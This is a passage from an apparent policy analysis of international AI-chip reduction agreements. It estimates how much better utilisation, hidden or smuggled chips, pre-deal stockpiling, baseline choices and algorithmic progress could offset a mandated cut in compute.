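Four stages lose 25% with 9 small batches and 15% with 17, which is the range the handbook gives.

Failures add to these losses, because one broken chip usually stops the whole job, which then restarts from the last saved copy of the model. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives a 91% chance that a cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs breaks down within three hours. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a main training run that restarted 103 times in about 20 days on 6,144 Nvidia GB300s, or once every 4.7 hours. The median restart took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new training step and another 50 minutes to get back to 95% of full speed. Nineteen times, the run crashed again before reaching that speed.

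A training run loses less time to communication, pipeline gaps and failures when it uses fewer chips. If the developer keeps the amount of data per step the same, each chip does more arithmetic between exchanges, and each pipeline gets more small batches. The failure rate falls in proportion to the number of chips. Meta's results with Llama 3 in 2024 suggest that the gain in MFU is small. The company got 43% on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384, so each chip did about 5% more work in the smaller cluster. Meta attributed the difference to each group of chips receiving a smaller share of the batch in the larger cluster.

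Memory bandwidth and clock speed limit each chip by the same amount whether it runs alone or in a cluster of ten thousand. A smaller cluster also has less total memory, so it may have to recalculate more results instead of storing them. A developer that loses half its chips might close its smaller sites and keep its largest cluster whole, in which case none of that cluster's efficiency losses would shrink.

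### What large training runs report

Developers used to publish higher figures than they do now. Google reported an MFU of 46% for PaLM in 2022, and Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3. Dean assumed 40% in his forecast. In Reflection's run, MFU was 21% at full speed and averaged 18% including the slow periods after restarts. It fell to 13.7% in a later phase with longer texts and to 7.7% with the longest texts.

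Figures for whole fleets are no better. Pedersen's team reviewed a group of Nvidia's large internal clusters and found that training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks, below the 35–50% they consider healthy. MFU data was available for only about a fifth of the workloads. A separate set of 608 jobs by an Nvidia research group averaged 25%. The Information, citing a person who had seen an internal memo, reported that xAI's MFU was about 11% across some 500,000 GPUs. A researcher at a rival company called that figure appallingly low, but said that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to get above 40%.

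| Run or fleet | Chips | Date | MFU | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 6,144 TPU v4 | 2022 | 46% | not given |
| Llama 3 | 8,192–16,384 H100 | 2024 | 38–43% | under 10% |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 128 H100 | 2025 | 56% | not given |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 608 jobs | 8–5,888 H100 per job | Aug–Sept 2025 | 25% | not given |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 6,144 GB300 | 2026 | 18–21% | 23% |
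| xAI, from The Information | about 500,000 GPUs | by May 2026 | 11% | not given |

The percentages are shares of the 16-bit peak, except possibly xAI's, whose basis is unknown. H100e uses the 8-bit peak. Published MFU usually leaves out the time lost to failures. Only 77% of the time in Reflection's run produced useful progress, partly because the company used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days. Multiplying 77% by the average MFU of 18% gives about 14% of the 16-bit peak for the whole period.

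The recent figures are low partly because chips have become faster. Each of Reflection's GB300s performed about 470 TFLOP/s, or 21% of its 2,250 TFLOP/s peak, while Meta got 400–430 TFLOP/s from each H100 two years earlier. Chips' peak arithmetic speed has grown faster than software's ability to use it. The models also differ. Llama 3 uses all its parameters for every token, whereas Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. This reduces the arithmetic but adds traffic between chips.

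High figures also need checking. One of the Nvidia jobs had a reported utilisation of 54%, but counters on the chips showed about 26%, and the reported figure fell to 18% after engineers corrected a mistake in how the software counted FLOP. Low figures can have simple causes. A robotics team using 256 H100s had left a debugging option on, and utilisation rose 2.5-fold when they removed it. Reflection cut the time per training step by 10% by replacing one small program that was crowding out communication. The useful share of its time rose from 73% to 92% after it combined its fixes for failures into a planned relaunch.

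The xAI case is harder to interpret, because the mixture of chips at the company's Memphis site can't alone explain an MFU of 11%. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* relays an investment bank's view that the site wasted so much capacity because it mixed 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, which left the fast chips waiting for the slow ones. But the H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, and the GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast. If every GB200 slowed to the pace of an H100, the site would lose only 12% of its peak.

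*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that gives further causes, including an ageing network and delays in connecting the site to two campuses more than ten miles away. A developer's MFU might fall for similar reasons if a treaty or an attack left it with parts of several clusters, of different ages and in different places.

### Reinforcement learning

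In reinforcement learning, where a developer trains a model on its own practice attempts, most of the chip time goes to generating the attempts. Reflection ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, with 3.9 to 5.4 chips generating attempts for every chip training on them. Only 16–20% of the chips were therefore training in the strict sense, and a published MFU for those chips would not measure how efficiently the rest were used.

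A model generates its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the parameters from memory but does little arithmetic with them, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. Developers can generate many answers together so that the chip uses each read of the parameters for all of them, though each answer needs its own memory.

When most chips are generating attempts, speeding up generation helps more than speeding up training. Suppose five chips generate attempts, one trains, and training uses every attempt. If engineers doubled the speed of generation, the same six chips could be rebalanced to do 71% more training. Doubling the speed of training instead would allow only 9% more. Known ways to speed up generation include using lower-precision numbers and adding a small draft model that predicts several tokens ahead for the large model to check. Reflection already uses both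 to serve Beam.

Reinforcement learning also works better with a damaged or scattered stock of chips. Chips that generate separate attempts don't need to exchange results at every step, and Reflection could often replace failed machines that were generating attempts without stopping the run. When a fault once took down several racks of 72 GPUs, the run lost about 7% of the attempts in one batch. An owner could use its remaining weakly connected chips to generate attempts and keep its best cluster for training.

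### How often chips are in use

Evidence on occupancy is much weaker than evidence on MFU, because cloud companies don't publish their occupancy rates. The best figure from a large commercial fleet comes from Google. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) reports that jobs of every size on the company's internal TPUs had all the chips they needed at once more than 95% of the time. Google's scheduler achieves this partly by interrupting medium-sized jobs to make room for others. The company published only relative changes in how much of that time the chips spent making progress. The 95% figure also doesn't cover chips that Google rents to customers.

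Other fleets appear to have more unused capacity. *DeepShare* (2026) cites production studies with GPU utilisation of 25–52%, and measured 19.8% over a week on a university cluster of 219 older GPUs. Jobs queued there while GPUs sat idle, because each group had a fixed quota and submitted most of its work during the day. Shared scheduling could put much of that idle capacity to use. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) reports that Alibaba also had many idle GPUs, but they were scattered across machines, lacked matching processors, or had been reserved by users. A large training run can't easily use such GPUs, although small experiments can.

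Chips that a job leaves unused can also serve as backups. Reflection assigns 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack to a main job and keeps the other eight for low-priority work, ready to take over when something fails. Adding those eight to the main job would give it an eighth more chips but make failures more disruptive.

Chips that serve users sit idle for short periods, which training could fill. BubbleTea, a research prototype, uses these gaps for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). *Harvesting Expert-Parallel Bubbles for Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that BubbleTea trained a median of 2.8 times faster than an earlier system. In 50 of 63 tests, it kept delays for users within 10% of those without training. The tests used models of up to 30 billion parameters, so they don't show that anyone could train a frontier model this way.

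Many larger claims of waste come from people who sell infrastructure. *都在说缺算力，90% 的AI芯片却被「浪费」了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, quotes the founder of an AI infrastructure company as saying that a laboratory like xAI may use less than 10% of its GPUs. The article also repeats a claim that 95% of spending on AI infrastructure goes to waste. A chip can run all day at an MFU of 10%, but the article treats that figure as if nine-tenths of the chips were idle. It also cites Epoch AI's finding that frontier developers use a minority of the world's compute. Most of the rest serves other users, but the article counts it as unused.

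### Whether scarcity makes developers more efficient

The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the usual example of scarcity leading to efficiency. It trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. The H800 has the same peak arithmetic speed, but its links to other chips in the same server are less than half as fast. V3 depended heavily on those links because it is a mixture-of-experts model. According to DeepSeek's technical report, communication between servers would have taken about as long as the arithmetic.

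DeepSeek's engineers wrote a new pipeline schedule, DualPipe, that feeds data in from both ends and exchanges tokens while the chips calculate. They set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication and sent each token to experts on at most four servers. They also saved enough memory to avoid a way of splitting the model that relies heavily on the slow links between chips. If communication would have taken as long as arithmetic, doing nearly all of it at the same time as the arithmetic could almost double each chip's output. The engineers also did most of the matrix multiplication in 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles its speed.

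DeepSeek then trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.66 million GPU-hours. With 37 billion parameters active for each token, that is about 340 TFLOP/s per chip, or 35% of the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek later reported 39%, which includes arithmetic that this estimate leaves out. Meta, which had no shortage of chips, got 400–430 TFLOP/s from each H100 when training Llama 3 with 16-bit numbers. In 2025 it reported 390 TFLOP/s per GPU for a Llama 4 model training on 32,000 GPUs with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek's hardware work therefore brought handicapped chips up to roughly the speed a well-supplied rival was already getting. Much of its low training cost came from the model's design, which counts as algorithmic progress.

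Other developers can copy these methods, since DeepSeek released much of the code in early 2025. Reflection also overlaps communication with arithmetic and uses open-source software for the traffic between experts. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the American think tank IFP, reports that 8-bit arithmetic was common at frontier companies by late 2025. Pedersen and colleagues found that large matrix multiplications on a GB200 ran about 1.8 times faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit numbers, but lower precision doesn't always speed up a whole training run. When a 6,144-GPU run had to switch from a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit numbers to 16-bit alone, its speed stayed roughly the same.

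A chip shortage would probably improve efficiency more in badly run fleets than in the best ones. Nvidia's researchers and xAI both had access to very large numbers of chips and got far less from each than DeepSeek did, which suggests that developers tolerate waste more easily when they have plenty of chips. When chips are expensive, an owner has more reason to pay engineers to look for a forgotten debugging option. But DeepSeek is a single example, chosen because it succeeded, and competition for chips already gives developers a reason to use them well, even if the stock isn't reduced.

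### Giving up the oldest chips first

If an agreement counted chips by number, owners could keep most of their computing capacity by giving up their oldest chips. Suppose that half of a fleet's chips are A100s, rated at 312 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and the other half are B200s. *ATTUNE* (2026), a paper on tuning training jobs, gives Nvidia's rating for the B200 as 2,250 TFLOP/s. Destroying all the A100s would remove half of the chips but only 312 / (312 + 2,250), or 12%, of peak capacity. The owner could make up the loss by raising utilisation of the remaining chips by 14%. To remove half of the capacity, starting with the oldest chips, inspectors would have to destroy all the A100s and 43% of the B200s, or about 72% of the fleet.

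Counting in H100e closes this loophole, because an owner has to hand over about seven A100s to get the same credit as for one B200. The count also needs a minimum performance threshold. Dean counts only chips with at least a quarter of the H100's processing performance, which includes the A100 but excludes the H20.

A single peak rate also leaves out memory bandwidth. The H20 can read about 4.0 terabytes a second from memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100, so it generates text well despite its low rating. The H200 has the same H100e rating as the H100 but over 40% more memory bandwidth. In the mixed fleet above, the A100s provide 12% of the arithmetic but about 20% of the memory bandwidth. Negotiators who cared about reinforcement learning or serving users would need to count bandwidth as well.

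Comparisons between chips also depend on numerical precision. The A100 cannot do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so it must train in 16-bit, while a B200 can reach 4,500 TFLOP/s in 8-bit. On that basis, the A100s provide only 6% of the fleet's training capacity. The newest generation of chips can also use 4-bit numbers, which the H100 generation cannot, and the B300 runs three times as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit. IFP estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026 if the newest chips are rated in 8-bit, and 49 times as much if they are rated in 4-bit. An equal percentage cut for both countries could therefore become unequal as 4-bit training spreads.

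Peak rates can also understate the older chips' share of training. If the B200s reached only 21% MFU, as Reflection's GB300s did, and the A100s reached an assumed 45%, the old half of the fleet would do 23% of the training. Inspectors would still do better to use peak rates, because owners can change how well they use a chip but not its peak rate.

### How large a cut better use could offset

The table combines possible improvements in MFU, useful time and occupancy. MFU is measured against the 16-bit peak, and useful time is the share of a run not lost to failures and restarts. The values for both are based on the runs above. The occupancy values are guesses, because no fleet-wide measurement exists.

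| Starting point | MFU | Useful time | Occupancy | Gain in output per chip | Cut it can offset in full | Training left after a 50% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run fleet | 38% to 43% | 90% to 95% | 90% to 95% | 1.26 times | 21% | 63% |
| Middle case | 25% to 35% | 85% to 92% | 80% to 90% | 1.70 times | 41% | 85% |
| Wasteful fleet | 20% to 35% | 80% to 92% | 75% to 90% | 2.42 times | 59% | 121% |

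Better use of the remaining chips could therefore offset a cut of 20% to 60% of the stock, measured in H100e, and about 40% is a reasonable middle estimate. The upper end assumes that all wasteful owners reach the bottom of Nvidia's healthy range, which would take skilled engineers and probably many months. A successful move to 8-bit or 4-bit training could raise the upper end above 60%.

The leading developers are probably closer to the well-run case than the average owner is, so they could offset only a smaller cut by raising utilisation. After a 90% cut, raising utilisation alone would allow between 13% and 24% of the original training. To keep training at its old level after a cut much deeper than 40%, most owners would have to take chips away from other work.

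## Hidden chips, early purchases and errors in the count

An agreed cut removes only chips that the other side knows about. Uncounted chips survive whatever percentage the negotiators choose, so they make up more of the remaining stock as the cut gets deeper. In an example from a reply to Greenblatt's proposal, a country wants to destroy 90% of its rival's chips but fails to count 5% of them. The rival then keeps about 15% of its original stock instead of 10%.

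That sum is slightly too high, because the intended 10% already includes a tenth of the chips that nobody counted. Let c be the cut and h the uncounted share of the true stock. The owner keeps 1 − c of the counted chips and all of the uncounted ones, which leaves this share of the original stock:

R = (1 − c)(1 − h) + h = (1 − c) + c · h

With c at 90% and h at 5%, R is 14.5%. Dividing R by the intended remainder, 1 − c, gives the factor by which the owner exceeds the target:

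R / (1 − c) = 1 + h · c / (1 − c)

| Cut | Intended remainder | Left if 1.5% is uncounted | Left if 5% is uncounted | Left if a third is uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 75.4% | 76.3% | 83.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50.8% | 52.5% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 11.4% | 14.5% | 40% |
| 99% | 1% | 2.5% | 6.0% | 34% |

If 5% of the chips go uncounted, the error hardly matters in a 25% cut, but a 99% cut leaves the owner with six times as many chips as intended. The share remaining can't fall below h, the uncounted share, however deep the cut.

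Negotiators could allow for hidden chips by demanding a deeper cut in the declared ones. If a rival hid 5% of its chips, it would have to destroy 94.7% of its declared chips to be left with 10% of its true stock. But the same cut would leave a country that had declared everything with only 5.3%, so honest countries would be worse off than those that hid chips.

Undercounting also changes the ratio between countries' chip stocks, which equal percentage cuts should preserve. If only China hid 5% of its chips, the American lead would shrink from 7 times China's stock to 4.8 times after a 90% cut and 1.2 times after a 99% cut. China has reason to worry too, because if the United States hid 5% of its chips, the hidden chips would equal about 35% of China's original stock, or three and a half times what China would have left after a 90% cut.

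### How well each side knows the other's stock

Greenblatt thinks intelligence agencies' estimates would probably be off by no more than 5%, which he considers good enough for a minimal version of his deal. He adds that ordinary business records should exist and that governments could help by proving to each other how many chips they have. The reply is less confident, noting that two published estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip output differ by 50%. It doubts that either country's intelligence agencies will do better than independent researchers in the next few years. China and the United States might also reasonably distrust production records from each other's chipmakers, especially if the talks were hurried.

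Other figures for Huawei in 2025 are just as far apart. American officials thought it could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips, while Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives a reported target of 400,000. If all of these were Ascend 910Cs, the difference would be about 154,000 H100e, nearly 8% of a Chinese stock of two million. Uncertainty about Huawei's output in a single year could therefore exceed Greenblatt's 5%.

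Uncertainty about Chinese production has much less effect on the world total. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimates, and still put its output at only about 5% of Nvidia's in computing power. For 2026, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites a range of 62,000 to 160,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's B300, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. The high estimate is 2.6 times the low one, but the difference is less than 2% of American production.

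Estimates of China's total stock also depend on what they include. Epoch AI's figures imply about two million H100e in China at the end of 2025, well below ChinaTalk's total, which includes rented Western capacity. An agreement would have to settle which country's count should include rented chips, or some might be counted twice and others not at all.

Concealment could also begin earlier than Greenblatt expects, long before anyone proposes a cut. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, predicts that China will conceal both its strengths and weaknesses in compute so that the United States can't anticipate what it will do. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has recommended that American intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute, which suggests it thinks their current ones are inadequate.

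### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is probably the largest source of error in counts of China's chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached China in violation of American export controls by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is 3% of the world's stock but about a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's compute.

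Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways. First, it added up cases from indictments and press investigations in which chips had allegedly left legal supply chains. The total was about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Nearly nine-tenths of that total comes from two cases, one involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The number of chips is uncertain in both. Prosecutors accuse the Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips but explicitly claim only that $510 million worth reached China. For Megaspeed, the model uses a range of zero to 50,000 chips.

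Epoch AI then scaled the total up to account for undetected cases. It assumed that investigators and journalists had found 25% of the diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. After discounting for false or exaggerated allegations, it arrived at a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The assumed detection rate accounts for most of the uncertainty.

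The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each sells. For 2024, the model uses 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averaged the results of the two methods, giving more weight to the first. The average has a narrower range than either result, but the methods share some of the same cases, so they aren't fully independent.

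The published estimates of chip smuggling are not independent of one another. CNAS (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Its search of three Chinese marketplaces found 132 listings, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though it described these data as patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI took much of its seller model from CNAS, and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure to reach its estimate of 452,000 H100 equivalents through 2025.

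Trade statistics are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100e, so smuggling through Malaysia alone could account for a quarter of the median estimate.

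Smuggled chips might not stay hidden from inspectors. China does not prohibit the sale of chips that American rules restrict, and the known buyers include an electrical appliance company. Inspectors with access to Chinese data centres could count these chips like any others, though a count based on Nvidia's sales records would miss them. The last column of the table above therefore shows a pessimistic case, in which China declares none of its smuggled chips and inspectors find none.

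### How many chips governments could trace

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about tracing chips, at least if the United States and China cooperate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, gives the project's estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide easily, and the two governments could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. New chips would be easier to trace because they come from so few factories.

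Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer following chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would first locate all the chips, then keep them under monitoring. Locating chips gets harder once they have left the factory. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, argue that the United States has little ability to audit what happens to its chips after they reach China.

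Monitoring new production would steadily reduce the uncertainty. Because the stock is growing so fast, a year of reliable factory records would cover more than half of it. If the stock kept growing 2.5 times a year and no more chips went missing, the 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate would fall from about 3% of the world total at the end of 2025 to about 0.5% two years later.

The 98.5% also depends on the total it is measured against. The project's supplement on covert projects, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. It estimates that if both sides carried out their plans competently, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100e before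 any later detection.

*Introducing Plan A* treats 98.5% as the share of each country's chips that the other can locate. But if China still held a tenth of the world's compute, hiding 1.4% of the world total would mean hiding about 14% of its own. A 90% cut to the chips that could be located would then leave China with nearly 23% of its original stock, compared with 11.4% if only 1.5% of its chips were hidden. The project's members disagreed about covert projects while writing the scenario and remain very uncertain.

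In the branch of the scenario that follows a Chinese covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100e at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million. Roughly half of the world's chips are used for AI research and development, so the covert project has about 0.5% as much compute for that purpose as the rest of the world. One of the scenario's authors argues that this would make its progress very slow. *Introducing Plan A* says the project would need more than a decade before it could start an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

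The project is so far behind partly because Plan A keeps a large legal stock. If governments destroyed 90% of the 200 million, 500,000 hidden H100e would equal 2.5% of the remaining legal stock. After a 99% cut, they would equal 25%.

### Buying before the rules change

Buyers who expect a cut may stock up first. American export controls are the closest precedent, because Chinese companies repeatedly had reason to expect they would lose access to chips. Washington restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, tightened the rules a year later, and in April 2025 began requiring a licence for the H20. By then, China had imported almost $18 billion of H20s, or about 220,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI.

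IFP estimates that Nvidia made a million H20s in 2024 and another 460,000 in the first half of 2025, even though the licence requirement came in April. That pace is consistent with companies buying early. But Chinese demand for AI chips was growing anyway, so we can't tell from the totals how many chips companies bought because they feared a ban.

Huawei's reserve of processor dies is clearer evidence that a stockpile can outlast a restriction. A die is the piece of silicon that holds the processor, which a manufacturer packages with memory to make a finished chip. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that a "die bank" of foreign-made silicon from TSMC kept Huawei's AI chip production going through 2024 and 2025, and that output would have been much lower without it. SemiAnalysis expected the reserve to run out within nine months, when the Chinese manufacturer SMIC should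 have enough capacity to take over.

A count of finished chips would have missed these dies. An agreement that halted production would therefore also need to count stocks of dies and high-bandwidth memory, which can be combined into new chips after the factories stop. High-bandwidth memory could be the tighter limit for China, which has almost no domestic supply of it.

Finished chips can also sit with the manufacturer. In January 2026, the United States began considering licences for H200 sales to China. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the new policy could let Chinese buyers get just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that China's own factories are expected to make that year. The Institute for Progress reports that Nvidia had 700,000 chips in inventory and had made about 250,000 more H200s by early March, when it reportedly paused production while it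 waited for Beijing to approve imports. If all these chips were H200s, they would equal nearly half of China's stock at the end of 2025. Negotiators would have to decide whether chips in a warehouse count towards the seller's stock, the buyer's, or neither.

When legal supply stops, some demand moves to the black market. In congressional testimony, Gregory Allen said there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but industry sources told him that large operations were running by early 2024. After the H20 restriction in April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips had been smuggled in about three months, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 44,000 H100e. Smugglers could get these chips because factories were still making them for other countries. A worldwide halt in production would leave smugglers with only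 the existing stock.

Buying early would change who owns the world's chips more than how many there are. Chipmakers can't quickly increase output, so most of the extra chips one country buys would otherwise have gone to another. If every country then cut its stock by the same percentage, a country that had bought heavily beforehand would keep its larger share of the total.

### How the baseline changes incentives

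The baseline is the stock from which negotiators measure the cut. If they use the stock on a future date, owners can keep more chips by buying extra ones before then. Under a 50% cut, an owner keeps one of every two extra chips, so each extra chip kept costs twice the normal price. Under a 90% cut, the owner keeps one in ten, so each costs ten times the normal price.

Ordinary growth could defeat such a rule even if nobody bought early. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, a 50% cut announced a year in advance would leave owners with 125% of the stock they had when it was announced, and a 90% cut would leave them with 25%. With six months' notice, the figures would be 79% and 16%.

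Setting the baseline at a past date removes the reward for buying early, because owners would have to give up any chips above their allowance. A fixed ceiling on the number of chips has the same effect for owners who have already reached it. Both rules increase the temptation to hide new purchases, as the table shows.

| Baseline | Chips kept for each extra one declared | Chips kept for each extra one hidden | Gain from hiding |
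|---|---|---|---|
| Stock on a future date, 50% cut | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stock on a future date, 90% cut | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Stock on a past date | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed ceiling, already reached | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An owner gains from hiding a chip only if nobody finds it. If inspectors confiscated every undeclared chip they found, an owner facing a 50% cut would expect to gain by hiding chips only if it thought the chance of detection was below 50%. With a 90% cut, it would expect to gain at any chance below 90%. Deeper cuts therefore need heavier penalties as well as better counts.

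If the agreement sets the cut as a share of each country's declared stock, a country could gain by declaring too few chips or too many, depending on how the agreement enforces the cut. Suppose a country has 100 chips and the cut is half. If it has to hand over half of the number it declares, it could declare 80, give up 40 and keep 60. If it is instead allowed to keep up to half of the number it declares, it could declare 120 and keep 60 without hiding any. Requiring inspectors to watch the destruction of half the declared chips, as well as check how many remain, would stop a country from gaining by declaring too many, because it would have to destroy 60 chips and would have only 40 left.

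If the baseline is a past date, inspectors can't count the chips that existed then, so they would have to rely on sales, customs and installation records, which are weakest for smuggled chips. A count on a future date allows physical inspection but gives owners time to prepare. Negotiators could reduce the problem by agreeing on a chip registry before they discuss the size of any cut, when owners have less to gain from leaving chips out.

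Companies and governments could see AI approaching the level that triggers Greenblatt's cut. If the cut applied to the stock of chips at that moment, they would have the same incentive to buy early as if the cut had been announced for a future date. Fixing the baseline in advance would remove that incentive, even if the trigger remained uncertain.

### What a hidden stock could do

Hidden chips could provide a larger share of training compute than their share of the stock, because their owner could devote them entirely to training. If a country normally spends 30% of its chip time on training, hiding 5% of its chips and using them only for training would preserve about 17% of its original training compute, at the same occupancy and MFU. Covert operation would probably be less efficient. If occupancy fell from 80% to 60% and MFU from 35% to 20%, the same chips would still provide about 7%.

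The covert project in Plan A would be large by today's standards. With 500,000 H100e and an MFU of 35% against the 8-bit peak, it could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about 17 days. At an MFU of 10%, it would need just under two months. The project would be small compared with the largest legal projects if those had kept growing until 2029. But if governments had limited legal training runs to well below Grok 4's size, it could carry out a run many times larger than the limit.

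Electricity is one constraint, since the project would draw about 375 megawatts at Dean's figure of 750 watts per H100e for chips made in 2025. Newer chips would need less. A few thousand missing chips are much harder to find than half a million because they draw far less power.

Maintenance is another problem for owners of smuggled chips. Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* quotes Nvidia's argument that building data centres from smuggled products is "a losing proposition" because the company provides service and support only for authorised ones. But Nvidia has an interest in making smuggling look unattractive, and the same article reports that one Chinese company handled nearly $400 million worth of racks, so buyers evidently thought the chips would be useful without official support. A lack of spare parts would matter more over several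 years. At a failure rate of 9% a year, a stock of 500,000 H100e would shrink to about 310,000 in five years.

China could not easily replace those losses from its own factories. IFP expects China's AI chip production in 2026 to be only 1–2% of American production, and an agreement would probably also put China's factories under inspection. The United States has access to far more production, so it could more easily rebuild a hidden stock if supply chain monitoring failed.

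A hidden stock of chips becomes less important if legal production continues. If it starts at 5% of a legal stock that grows 2.5-fold a year, it falls to 2% after one year and 0.8% after two, even if none of its chips fail. If production stops everywhere, both stocks wear out at about the same rate, and the hidden one stays near 5% of the legal one. Limits on new chips make a cut last longer, but they also preserve the advantage of anyone who kept chips out of the count.

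## Whether better algorithms make up for lost chips

A cut that lowers training compute may not hold AI back for long, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Algorithm-adjusted compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. How soon it recovers from a cut depends on how fast algorithms improve and whether they keep improving when researchers have fewer chips for experiments.

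### The argument that the remaining chips are enough

Developers need very few chips to match the leading models of a few years ago. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and that DeepSeek trained V3 with 3.4 × 10^24, about a sixth as much. A March 2025 update of V3 scored 136.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, while GPT-4 scored 125.8. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, or about one for every 8,000 running worldwide at the end of 2025. If 99.9% of those chips were removed, the rest would still be enough for seven such runs at once.

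Some sceptics expect efficiency to improve far beyond this. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, argues that the main bottleneck to artificial general intelligence is researchers testing ideas on toy models and publishing the results. He thinks that once they have found and understood a new approach, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. A reader cited this argument in a reply to the Plan A scenario and concluded that limits on giant data centres would give humanity more time but might not be enough to save it. With a learning algorithm a hundred times as efficient as today's, a developer could do as much with 1% of its present chips as it can now do with all of them.

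The same reader wanted governments to restrict the publication of new learning algorithms, as the US government has long restricted information about military radar and nuclear weapons. Plan A instead calls for AI research to be open, so that companies have less to gain from racing to discover new methods, and for regulators to steer companies towards improving models through larger training runs. It acknowledges that any new method would also reach covert projects. For a project with 500,000 hidden H100e, a tenfold gain in efficiency would be equivalent to adding 4.5 million more.

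Chip limits could even lead to a new approach sooner. If companies can't improve language models by adding chips, they may move money and researchers into alternatives while they still have plenty of both. But the alternatives would probably need GPUs too, and a strict limit might drive investors away from AI research altogether.

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), published by the British policy institute Chatham House, makes a less drastic case based on American export controls. It argues that developers can now improve models through more efficient algorithms and better design, and that Chinese laboratories are adapting to chip limits this way. Its main example is DeepSeek's cheap but competitive model. However, the article accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, and it recommends compute thresholds for training powerful AI, which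 would be of little use if compute no longer mattered. DeepSeek's success shows that a follower can catch up cheaply with existing models, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could reach new capabilities with fewer chips.

### The delay from a cut in training compute

Let r be the share of training compute left after a cut, and a the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year. If training compute then stays constant, algorithm-adjusted compute is back at its old level when r · a^t equals 1, which gives the delay in years:

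t = ln(1/r) / ln a

If efficiency grows threefold a year, halving training compute causes a delay of about 7.6 months, and a 90% cut causes a delay of about 25 months. At sixfold growth, the delays are about 4.6 and 15 months. A 99% cut causes twice the delay of a 90% cut, or about 50 months at threefold growth.

These figures apply to cuts in training compute, which can be smaller than cuts in chips because owners can make better use of the chips they have left. In the middle case for such improvements, halving the stock left 85% of the original training. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, it would make up the other 15% in less than two months.

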